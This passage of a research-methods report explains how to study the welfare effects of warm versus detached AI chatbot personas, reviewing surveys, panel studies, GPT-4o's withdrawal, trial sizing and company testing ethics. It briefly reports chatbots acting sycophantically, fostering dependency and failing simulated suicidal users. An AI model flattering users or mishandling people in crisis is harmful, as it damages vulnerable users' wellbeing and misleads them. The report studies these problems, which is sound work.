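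Cause and effect may also go the other way, because people who become lonely during a study may start talking to a chatbot more. Surveys of current users also miss people who have quit. Missing those who felt worse and deleted the app makes it look safer than it is, while missing those who wanted company after a divorce, felt better and stopped makes it look more harmful. Data from the remaining users can't show which of these groups is larger.

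### What one survey can show

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) has all of these problems. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other people who used them equally intensively. The gap was 0.48, apparently in points on a seven-point scale.

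The size of the gap depends on what the model adjusts for. The gap is 0.22 in a model that adjusts for how many friends and relatives people could confide in, but not for intensity. People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and had much lower wellbeing, so their small networks may explain part of the gap, unless the chatbots had made the networks smaller.

"Intensity" also measures more than time, including whether people are proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Higher intensity went with higher wellbeing, but that could just be because cheerful people more readily say they are proud of something.

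Companionship users are also hard to separate from everyone else. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Participants needed more than a month's experience and at least three characters, and half had used the platform for over a year, so the sample left out people who quit early.

The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* goes further than the survey supports, because the researchers measured everyone only once and could not observe a change in loneliness. They also say that low wellbeing may lead people to AI companionship rather than the other way round.

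### What a company can see in its own data

A company can observe what people do instead of relying only on what they remember. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of its Advanced Voice Mode for three months and collected 4,076 answers to a pop-up survey. Signs of emotional engagement were rare overall and common only among a small group of heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more distressed when its voice or personality changed.

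A platform-wide average could hide a change in this small group's welfare, and the survey can't show whether their welfare changed because people answered it only once. The survey also appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where Advanced Voice Mode had by then launched.

The way the researchers picked heavy users can also mislead readers. Anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it. People therefore joined on a day of unusually heavy use, and their use would tend to fall afterwards even if nothing about ChatGPT or their lives had changed.

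Comparisons of voice and text show most clearly how observational data can mislead. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, Phang and colleagues found most emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers assigned people to voice or text in the ChatGPT trial, text users showed more emotional cues, according to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). One count is per conversation and the other averages across messages, which may explain part of the reversal. People probably also choose voice when they have something personal to discuss. A company would have the same problem if it compared customers who had picked a "friendly" setting with those who had picked an "efficient" one.

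### Following the same people for a year

Repeated surveys can at least show what came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the 2,149 participants could answer four surveys, four months apart. In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time.

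People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people whose social use had increased tended to report more isolation four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

To study changes like these, researchers use panel models, which separate a person's usual level from their ups and downs. Suppose Ann usually scores 5 out of 7 for loneliness and talks to a chatbot four days a week, while Ben usually scores 2 and talks to one on a single day. Ann is lonelier and uses the chatbot more, but her shyness could explain both. A panel model compares Ann with herself. If she talks to the chatbot six days a week in spring, does her loneliness rise above 5 in summer? In symbols,

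$$L_{it} = \bar{L}_i + l_{it}, \qquad U_{it} = \bar{U}_i + u_{it}$$

$$l_{i,t+1} = a\,l_{it} + b\,u_{it} + e_{i,t+1}$$

Here $\bar{L}_i$ and $\bar{U}_i$ are person $i$'s usual loneliness and use, and $l_{it}$ and $u_{it}$ are how far the person is above or below those levels in survey $t$. $a$ measures how much a lonely spell carries over to the next survey, and $e$ is what the model leaves unexplained. The number of interest is $b$, which measures how much lonelier than usual people become after using chatbots more than usual. A matching equation predicts use from earlier loneliness. Anything constant about Ann, such as her shyness, is part of her usual levels, so it doesn't affect $l_{it}$ or $u_{it}$.

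Events in Ann's life can still affect the comparison. If her mother falls ill in March, Ann may ask a chatbot for advice that spring and stop seeing her friends by summer. Her chatbot use would rise first, but the illness would have caused both changes. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. These were not followed by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. Gradual changes, such as a friendship slowly cooling, are harder to capture with a list of events.

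Chatbot use can also come before loneliness without causing it. Ann might start talking to a chatbot because her best friend has announced a move to Australia, and become lonely only when the friend leaves. Panel models also require the gap between surveys to match the timing of the effect. If chatbot use made people lonelier for a week or two, surveys four months apart could miss it. And $b$ is an average, so it could be near zero if chatbots helped shy people and harmed sociable ones.

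In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains the different results on the two measures by describing social connection as closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly alter. Her explanation is plausible, but the isolation measure was a single question, and answers to single questions vary a good deal by chance, so the finding that chatbot use precedes isolation needs to be replicated. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Only 979 people, or 46%, answered all four surveys.

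### Does the assistant take time from people?

In the September 2026 follow-up study, Zhang and colleagues looked for a reason companionship might lower wellbeing. They surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year and asked how much time they spent with other people in person. Those who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship, or made more personal disclosures to them spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

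For intensity, the first link was -0.17 and the second about 0.14, both in standardized units. Multiplying them gives the part of the association that runs through time with people:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

Less time with people accounts for only a quarter to a third of the association between chatbot engagement and wellbeing, although the paper's abstract states that it mainly explained the link. The rest of the association, -0.06, was larger but not statistically significant.

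The bigger weakness is that the figures for current chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all come from the second survey. The first survey didn't ask about time with people, so nobody knows whether that time had fallen. A person who became depressed in the spring might see fewer friends and chat to a character more, which would produce the same numbers. The researchers checked this partly by blending the first and second measurements of chatbot use. The association with wellbeing stayed negative, but it shrank as they gave the earlier measurement more weight. If chatbot use slowly lowered wellbeing, earlier use should also be associated with lower wellbeing.

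The study also shows how losing participants can create a false decline. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. But the first average covers 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, and people with low wellbeing at the start were more likely to return. Single people were also more likely to return, and made up 41% of the first group and 52% of the second. The lower average therefore does not show that a year with AI companions made people less satisfied.

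Most of the missing participants had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them. To correct for the loss, Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and included it in their models. They based the estimate partly on how many Prolific tasks the person had completed, which strongly predicted who came back. This correction works if the number of tasks is not independently related to later wellbeing, but it might be, for example if people out of work complete more surveys.

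The researchers were right to keep all 108 people who had given up chatbots in the main analysis and count their current use as zero, because dropping them would have limited the results to people who still used chatbots.

### Use is not persona

None of these studies compared a warm persona with a detached one.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Did they measure persona? |
|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | How often people used any chatbot socially | No. Asking a businesslike assistant for advice about a life decision would count as social use. |
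| Zhang and colleagues, single survey | Reasons for use, intensity, disclosure, and topics of donated chats | No. They classified what people used characters for, not how warmly the characters spoke. |
| Zhang and colleagues, one-year follow-up | Intensity, companionship use, disclosure and time with people | No. |
| Phang and colleagues | Use, survey answers and emotional signs in conversations | In part. They detected pet names and personal questions from the assistant, but did not compare versions that differed in warmth. |

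Measuring how close people feel to an assistant doesn't fill this gap. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. Three quarters of the participants named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. People in the closer groups felt that their need for connection was much better satisfied, but the groups differed only weakly in loneliness. Two people can use the same persona and end up in different groups, so a person's group describes their bond with the assistant rather than the assistant's manner.

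Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, come closer by comparing products. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Comparison groups had posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, about voice assistants, or about no AI at all. The researchers matched people on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

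$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Replika}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the season. The share of Replika users' posts that a classifier labelled as lonely rose afterwards by 0.44 to 0.58 more than in the comparison groups. These figures are apparently percentage points, which would mean about one extra lonely post in every 200. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts also rose more in the Replika group.

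The calculation is valid only if both groups would have changed equally without Replika. Yuan and colleagues report that the groups' trends were parallel beforehand, which is evidence against gradual differences but not sudden ones. Someone who joins a Replika forum the week after a breakup would have written sadder posts anyway. The forum also gives people a new place to discuss loneliness, so their posts might change even if their feelings don't. Even a valid result would reflect the effect of Replika as a whole, including its romantic roleplay, and not just its warmth.

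Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to use companion chatbots would be neither practical nor ethical. Guingrich and Graziano did randomly assign people to Replika, but only for three weeks. The argument against random assignment is stronger for a study in which people already in distress would use a chatbot for a year.

### Releases, updates and withdrawals

When a company imposes a persona change on its users, they don't choose the date, which avoids one of these problems. If the company releases a warmer persona in some countries before others, researchers can compare changes in users' welfare in the countries that have it with changes in those that don't have it yet.

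When a company releases a persona in different countries at different times, researchers need to be careful about which countries they compare. Suppose country A gets the persona in January and country B in April, and each month of use makes people one point lonelier on a 100-point scale. In April, loneliness rises by one point in B, but it also rises by one point in A, where people are in their fourth month of use. A researcher who uses A as the comparison will find no effect. Only countries that don't have the persona yet make a fair comparison, and none are left once the release is complete. If the company randomizes the order, and there are enough countries or groups of users, the release is a randomized trial until all of them have the persona.

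Ordinary updates change several things at once. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that some updates to GPT-4o had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". A study of users before and after such an update would measure the effects of agreement as much as those of warmth.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o looks more promising, because many users loved its manner. In early August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default and cut off most users' access, then brought it back after protests. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. To estimate the welfare effects of either withdrawal with difference-in-differences, researchers would have needed several things that are hard to get.

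- **Answers from before the change.** The August switch was sudden, so only a survey already under way could have recorded how people felt beforehand. The February date came with 15 days' notice, but a survey in those two weeks would have reached people who were already upset.
- **A comparison group on the same path.** Users of newer ChatGPT models are the obvious candidates. But by January only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, and the people who had stayed with it for months may have had quite different lives.
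- **A complete withdrawal.** GPT-4o came back after August. Before February, some users were building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports. OpenAI also left access for software developers unchanged at the time. Those who found a substitute were probably among the most attached.
- **A change in warmth and little else.** GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in abilities as well as manner. By February, OpenAI had also used complaints about the loss of GPT-4o's warmth to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added warmth settings, so the contrast in manner had probably shrunk.

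The newer models may not have been less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and found no significant difference in empathy. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o, and empathy is only part of warmth. Still, researchers would have to score replies from GPT-4o and its replacement themselves before treating the switch as a change from warm to cool.

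### Why grief doesn't measure the effect

The published studies of the withdrawal mostly analyse what people posted. Huiqian Lai examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days and found that users mourned the model much as people mourn a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) covers 150 posts in Japanese and English from two days in August 2025. Japanese posts mostly expressed loss, while English ones included more anger and jokes.

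Like the Reddit posts about chatbot addiction, expressions of grief over losing a model show that some people had become deeply attached to it, but not how many. They also can't show whether the model had been good for those people, because people feel terrible whether they lose a good friend or give up cigarettes.

Even a perfect survey of everyone who lost the model would leave this question open. Suppose their loneliness averaged 50 out of 100 while they had GPT-4o and 56 two weeks after losing it, and nothing changed in the comparison group. Then losing the model made them 6 points lonelier on average. But the effect of having had it depends on how lonely they would have been if they had never used it, which nobody observed.

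| | Model did harm | Model helped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the model (not observed) | 45 | 60 |
| While using it | 50 | 50 |
| Two weeks after losing it | 56 | 56 |
| Effect of having had it | 5 points lonelier | 10 points less lonely |

Following people for longer would help. If their loneliness fell to 46 after six months, the harmful version would look more likely. But by then, some would have moved to another companion and others would have made friends.

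The distress is still a harm caused by withdrawing a model that people have become attached to, so it is also a risk of encouraging that attachment. A company that has to retire a persona could measure the distress and what follows it by retiring it on randomly chosen dates for different users. The company would need to start surveying users months before any announcement and continue for at least six months after the last retirement date.

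## How many people, for how long, and who may be harmed

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike on average, but in a small trial chance can still leave one group lonelier than the other. The number of people researchers need depends mostly on how small an effect they want to detect.

### Sample size

Suppose researchers compare a warm arm with a detached arm of the same size. They use a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Each arm then needs

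$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people, where $d$ is the effect in SD, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.2 SD takes 392 people per arm, and an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570.

Adjusting for each person's score before the trial reduces these numbers. If the earlier and later scores correlate at $\rho$, researchers can multiply $n$ by $1 - \rho^2$. A correlation of 0.8 cuts 1,570 to about 565.

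That correlation is optimistic for a long trial. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, examined 20 health trials that followed people for between a week and two years. The correlation averaged 0.50 and was lower when the surveys were further apart. The UK trial seems to have had higher correlations, as the widths of its intervals imply values of about 0.8. It combined 23 answers into two scores and measured people only a month apart. Researchers planning a six-month trial with a single loneliness questionnaire should assume a correlation of about 0.5.

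| Effect to detect | No adjustment | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 392 per arm | 294 | 141 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 1,177 | 565 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 |

These are the numbers of people who must answer the final survey. If 30% drop out, a study that needs 1,177 responses must recruit about 1,680 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for novel causal claims, which raises the required sample size by about 70%.

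Few individuals would notice an effect of 0.05 SD, but it could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and we call the loneliest 5% of users severely lonely. If a persona made everyone 0.05 SD lonelier, that share would rise to about 5.5%, which is about half a million more people for every 100 million users. Almost any effect looks important when multiplied by 100 million, so we should also consider how hard it is to avoid. Changing a default tone is easy, so even an effect of 0.05 SD is worth knowing about.

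Large platforms can enrol enough people. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, an app for neighbours. But a platform that records behaviour automatically still has to survey its users to measure loneliness. If 100,000 people entered a persona trial and a tenth answered the survey, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.06 SD without baseline scores. The kinds of people who answered might also differ between the persona groups.

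### Showing that an effect is negligible

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, where the claim was almost always based on a non-significant test. In an equivalence test, researchers must state the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether they can rule out effects at least that large.

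Researchers first choose a margin, such as 0.1 SD. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −0.1 SD or lower and one to rule out an effect of +0.1 SD or higher. If both succeed, they can call the personas equivalent for practical purposes. They can also check this by seeing whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1 SD. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its side.

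Kirk and colleagues report 95% intervals, which are about a fifth wider than 90% intervals. Converted to 90%, their intervals are −0.04 to 0.04 SD for emotional health and −0.01 to 0.09 SD for social health.

| Margin | Emotional health | Social health |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| 0.05 SD | Equivalent, but only just | Undecided |
| 0.03 SD | Undecided | Undecided |

With a margin of 0.1 SD, four weeks of warmth made no meaningful difference to average wellbeing, but if the margin is 0.05 SD, the same data show that the warm models may still have improved social health by a meaningful amount. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before they see any results.

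There is no agreed way to choose the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better after an improvement of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers could find the equivalent change for loneliness by asking participants whether they feel less lonely than a month ago. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, had no substantive basis for a margin and used 0.10 SD. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per arm, that would be about 0.41 SD, four times the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. A company should not be able to call its persona harmless using a margin that is wide only because its trial was small.

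If a company only needs to rule out harm, one of the two one-sided equivalence tests is enough. The UK results rule out that warm models lowered average social health by more than about 0.02 SD compared with detached ones. Showing equivalence within 0.1 SD in both directions takes 1,713 people per arm, by Lakens's calculation, if the true effect is zero and there are no baseline scores. A margin of 0.05 SD takes about 6,850 per arm.

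### Harm that an average hides

Some people can be harmed even when the averages are equivalent. If 4% of people became one SD less emotionally healthy and the other 96% did not change, the average would fall by 0.04 SD, which is within the UK trial's interval. The trial is therefore compatible with serious harm to one participant in 25, or to more if others benefited.

Researchers can look for such people by counting how many in each arm got worse by more than a preset amount. This also takes a large trial. Each arm would need about 2,200 people to detect a rise from 5% to 7% in the share who got worse.

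Kirk and colleagues also express their "decoupled dependency" pattern, in which separation distress rose while liking fell, as a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who must receive a warm model instead of a detached one for one more person to show the pattern:

$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{share in warm arms} - \text{share in detached arms}}$$

They report a figure of 23, so the difference is 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Given the odds ratio of 1.28 that accompanies it, the shares must have been about 25% and 21%. (Versions of the paper differ slightly, and the odds ratio of 1.32 given earlier would make the figure about 20.)

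The number needed to harm falls to 11, a difference of about 9.1 points, when the researchers compare people who discussed their own lives with a warm model and people who debated politics with a detached one. This is about what we would expect if warmth and personal topics each had their own effect and neither made the other worse. Each had a number needed to harm of 23 by itself, or an increase of about 4.3 points. Together, the two increases come to about 8.7 points, or one person in 11.5.

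"Harm" is a strong word for a pattern that depends only on the direction of two estimated slopes, however slight. The statistical model also pulls each person's slope towards the average, which was rising, so it can assign an upward trend to people whose own answers show little increase. Some analyses in the supplement consider the size of the slopes, but the headline figures don't. No clinician assessed the participants, and a person could show the pattern without losing sleep, friends or control over their use of the assistant.

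The researchers also tested only whether warm models increased the pattern, so their one-sided p-value of 0.025 is equivalent to 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 8.7 points, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from about 12 to the thousands. The evidence for the combined figure is stronger (one-sided p = 0.002), but that figure is for a change of persona and topic together.

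The number needed to harm would be more useful if harm were defined as trying and failing to cut down use, or as a depression score crossing the level that calls for an assessment.

### How long to run the trial, and who is left at the end

The appeal of warmth faded over the UK trial's four weeks, so short trials overstate it. Harm from lost friendships would appear more slowly than novelty fades, so a trial meant to detect that harm should last at least six months.

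A longer trial is better for studying slow harm, even though it usually means fewer participants. Suppose the budget pays for 6,000 people for one month or 1,000 people for six, and any two surveys correlate at 0.5. The smallest detectable effect would be about 0.06 SD in the month-long trial. In the six-month trial, it would be about 0.15 SD in the final survey, or about 0.10 SD if the researchers averaged six monthly surveys. Averaging helps most if the effect is steady, because an effect that appeared only in the sixth month would shrink to a sixth of its size in the average.

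Dropout matters more as a trial gets longer. Kirk and colleagues lost only 9% of those who started, with no detectable difference between arms, but even that could bias the result. If dropouts from the warm arms were 0.5 SD worse off than those who stayed, and dropouts from the detached arms were no different from those who stayed, the warm persona would look 0.045 SD better than it was. With 30% dropout, the error would be 0.15 SD, larger than most of the effects researchers are looking for. Equal dropout rates don't prevent this, because different kinds of people may leave each arm.

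The follow-up should continue after participants lose access. Kirk and colleagues asked people in the final session whether they expected to miss the AI, but did not survey them again afterwards. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. People who chose a companion app are likely to be more attached than trial participants, and people may mispredict their grief. Surveys one and three months after access ends would show whether distress faded, and whether people had gone back to friends or found another chatbot.

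### Young, isolated and unwell users

Trials often leave out the people a warm persona might affect most. The UK trial admitted only adults. Researchers also often exclude people with serious mental illness for their own safety, so those trials can't measure how the persona affects them.

Including a few vulnerable people in a study isn't enough to show whether warmth affects them differently. If one participant in ten is very lonely, testing whether warmth affects them 0.1 SD more than it affects everyone else takes about 11 times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.1 SD. That is over 17,000 per arm if the analysis doesn't adjust for baseline scores. If half the participants are very lonely, that multiple falls to four. Researchers who care about lonely users should therefore recruit them deliberately.

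Searching the data for groups that fared worse produces false alarms. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, made 518 subgroup comparisons, and only five remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would make about 26 of the 518 look significant at the usual threshold. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* found no significant differences in the effects of its wellbeing app by demographics or initial mental health. However, that trial didn't compare personas, and not finding a difference between groups is weak evidence that none exists.

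The best evidence on minors is about their preferences. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two conversations between a chatbot and a student who felt ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the other, it was kind but impersonal and pointed out that AI has no feelings. The two conversations were almost the same length and gave similar guidance.

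| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 of the adolescents. Those who preferred the relational chatbot had more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one (51.3 versus 44.9, on a scale with an SD of 10) and poorer family relationships (46.6 versus 51.9). These differences are large but imprecise, because only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot.

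The adolescents read conversations that someone else had supposedly had with the chatbots, and never used either one themselves. So Kim and colleagues can't tell us whether a warm persona would comfort an anxious 13-year-old or make them dependent. But their result does mean that anxious adolescents may be especially likely to choose warmth if a company offers it as a setting.

Researchers have used simulated users to study people in crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots with invented people, such as an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. It counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five red flags. With Replika and three Character.AI characters, 30% to 100% of conversations met that standard when the user was thinking about suicide, and 70% to 100% when the user was planning it. Gemini,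 GPT and Claude had lower rates at the planning stage.

These results are a good reason to worry about companion apps, but they are not evidence that warmth caused the failures. One of the three Character.AI characters was a bully. Grok, a general-purpose assistant, reached 100% for every simulated user who was planning suicide. The products differ in their models and safety training, and each percentage comes from only ten conversations. A fair test would run the same crisis conversations on one model with both the warm and the detached persona.

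De Freitas suggests that adolescents, and older people who have lost relatives or pets they cared for, may be particularly vulnerable to companions that appear to need them. This is plausible but has not been tested directly. No published trial appears to show that the long-term welfare effects of a warm persona, compared with a detached one, differ for minors, isolated people or people with mental illness.

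### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a warm persona causes a psychiatric crisis in one user in 10,000. In a product with 100 million users, that is 10,000 people. In a trial of 2,000 people, half of whom get the warm persona, the chance of seeing no such crisis is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

Nine trials out of ten would miss it completely. The tenth would probably record a single case, which could easily have happened anyway.

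When a trial records no cases among $n$ people, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Participants in the UK trial could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. With no harm reported among 1,996 people, the rate of harm that people would report this way could be as high as about one in 665, or one in 270 for the roughly 800 people in the warm arms.

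Detecting a difference between personas is even harder. If such crises occur in one person in 10,000 with a detached persona and two in 10,000 with a warm one, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each arm for 80% power, so only a company with a very large user base could run the trial.

Case reports can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to measure. For example, a doctor might use dates and transcripts to describe how a patient's delusions grew during weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Several similar reports would justify a closer look, but they can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

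Drug regulators compare the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular problem with the share for other drugs, and the same method would work for personas. Suppose 40 of 2,000 complaints about a warm persona mention a crisis (2%), compared with 30 of 6,000 complaints about other personas (0.5%). The ratio is 4, which is a reason to investigate. But people already in distress may have chosen the warm persona, or news stories may have prompted its users to report. The ratio would also rise if users of the warm persona complained less about dull replies, even if it caused no more crises.

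A company can study rare, serious events better by assigning the persona at random during a large release and monitoring both groups. Conversation logs alone would be misleading, because people may tell a warm assistant about a crisis that they would have hidden from a detached one. The warm group would then seem to have more crises when it had only disclosed more of them. Information from outside the conversation, such as records of hospital visits that users consent to share, would help distinguish a difference in crises from a difference in disclosure. Clinicians should review the cases without knowing which persona each user had.

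## Running such an evaluation responsibly inside an AI company

AI companies already run A/B tests, in which a product team gives two random groups of users different versions of a product and usually keeps the one that people rate higher or return to more often. Companies can use the same software to assign personas in a welfare trial, but they have to measure different outcomes and ask participants for specific consent.

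Retention, the share of users who come back, is a poor guide to welfare. If a warm assistant persuades a lonely user to join a choir, and the user then opens the app half as often, that user lowers the warm version's score in an A/B test. A user who can't sleep without talking to the assistant raises it. Product changes can also do harm that nobody is measuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that changes to ChatGPT in 2025 destabilized some of its users. One of the first signs was a run of puzzling emails to OpenAI's leaders from people who felt that the chatbot understood them in a way no person ever had.

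Unlike academics, a company can study its own current assistant in ordinary use and measure minutes of use from its logs. It can also keep a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on one version after everyone else moves to another. If a company made a warm persona the default in January and kept 1% of new users on a detached one until December, it could compare the two for a year. Both groups would need the same model upgrades and safety fixes, or the company would end up comparing an old model with a new one. It would also have to survey people in both groups, with their consent.

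### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known cautionary example of a company experiment is Facebook's study of 689,003 users, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts.

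The researchers did not ask these users whether they wanted to take part, and treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University, whose researchers had worked on the study, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

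Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, defended such experiments by arguing that people object when a company compares A with B, even though they would have accepted either one if the company had imposed it on everyone without testing. This is a good argument for testing personas before releasing them, but a weaker one for testing them in secret, especially when researchers need people to answer questions about loneliness for months and so have to contact them anyway.

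### Before anyone takes part

The trial should start from a decision the company has to make, such as whether new adult users get the warm persona by default. A general question, such as how warmth affects wellbeing, makes it easy for managers to find support for whatever they already planned. The company should write down who will decide and what that person will do after each possible result.

Researchers then preregister the trial by publishing their planned outcomes, margins, exclusions and analysis before they collect data. The hardest choice is usually the margin, the largest harm the company would accept. The most common mistake is a plan vague enough to allow several analyses. Even careful plans have gaps. Kirk and colleagues preregistered the UK trial's comparison of warm and detached models but not every detail of the statistical model, and they later regrouped their outcomes when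 correcting for the number of tests. They disclosed both points, and rerunning the correction as planned gave the same pattern of results. Their plan also covered the model's influence on moral views and donations, which they intend to report separately. The plan is public, so readers can check whether those results appear.

The next step is independent ethics review. The UK trial went through the AI Security Institute's own review process and a research ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute. A company could likewise pair an internal review, by people who know the product, with an outside board that can refuse permission. US federal research rules generally don't bind privately funded studies, so the company may have to seek review voluntarily. It's tempting to avoid review by calling the trial product improvement, or to put it off until the design is too far along to change.

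### Piloting the personas with simulated conversations

Before people use the personas for months, the company should check them for obvious dangers. It can do much of this with scripted or simulated users, and several companies have published such tests.

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AIs, and ChatGPT thanks them but encourages them to spend time with people. Automated graders judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 hard conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version.

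Clinicians also found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. But across OpenAI's mental health tests, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The 97% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply, and experts may dispute some replies that meet it.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users ChatGPT had by September 2026 would be 1.8 million people. Estimates of anything this rare depend heavily on the detector's errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attached users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 who are attached and about 1,000 who aren't. The uncorrected count would be more than seven times the true number. In a persona trial, a warm assistant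 might also prompt affectionate language from people who aren't attached, so the detector's error rate could differ between arms.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of emotional reliance and five other risks for users under 18. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases and warns against reading the scores as a measure of how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

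In December 2025, Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and asked them to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes this pattern to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

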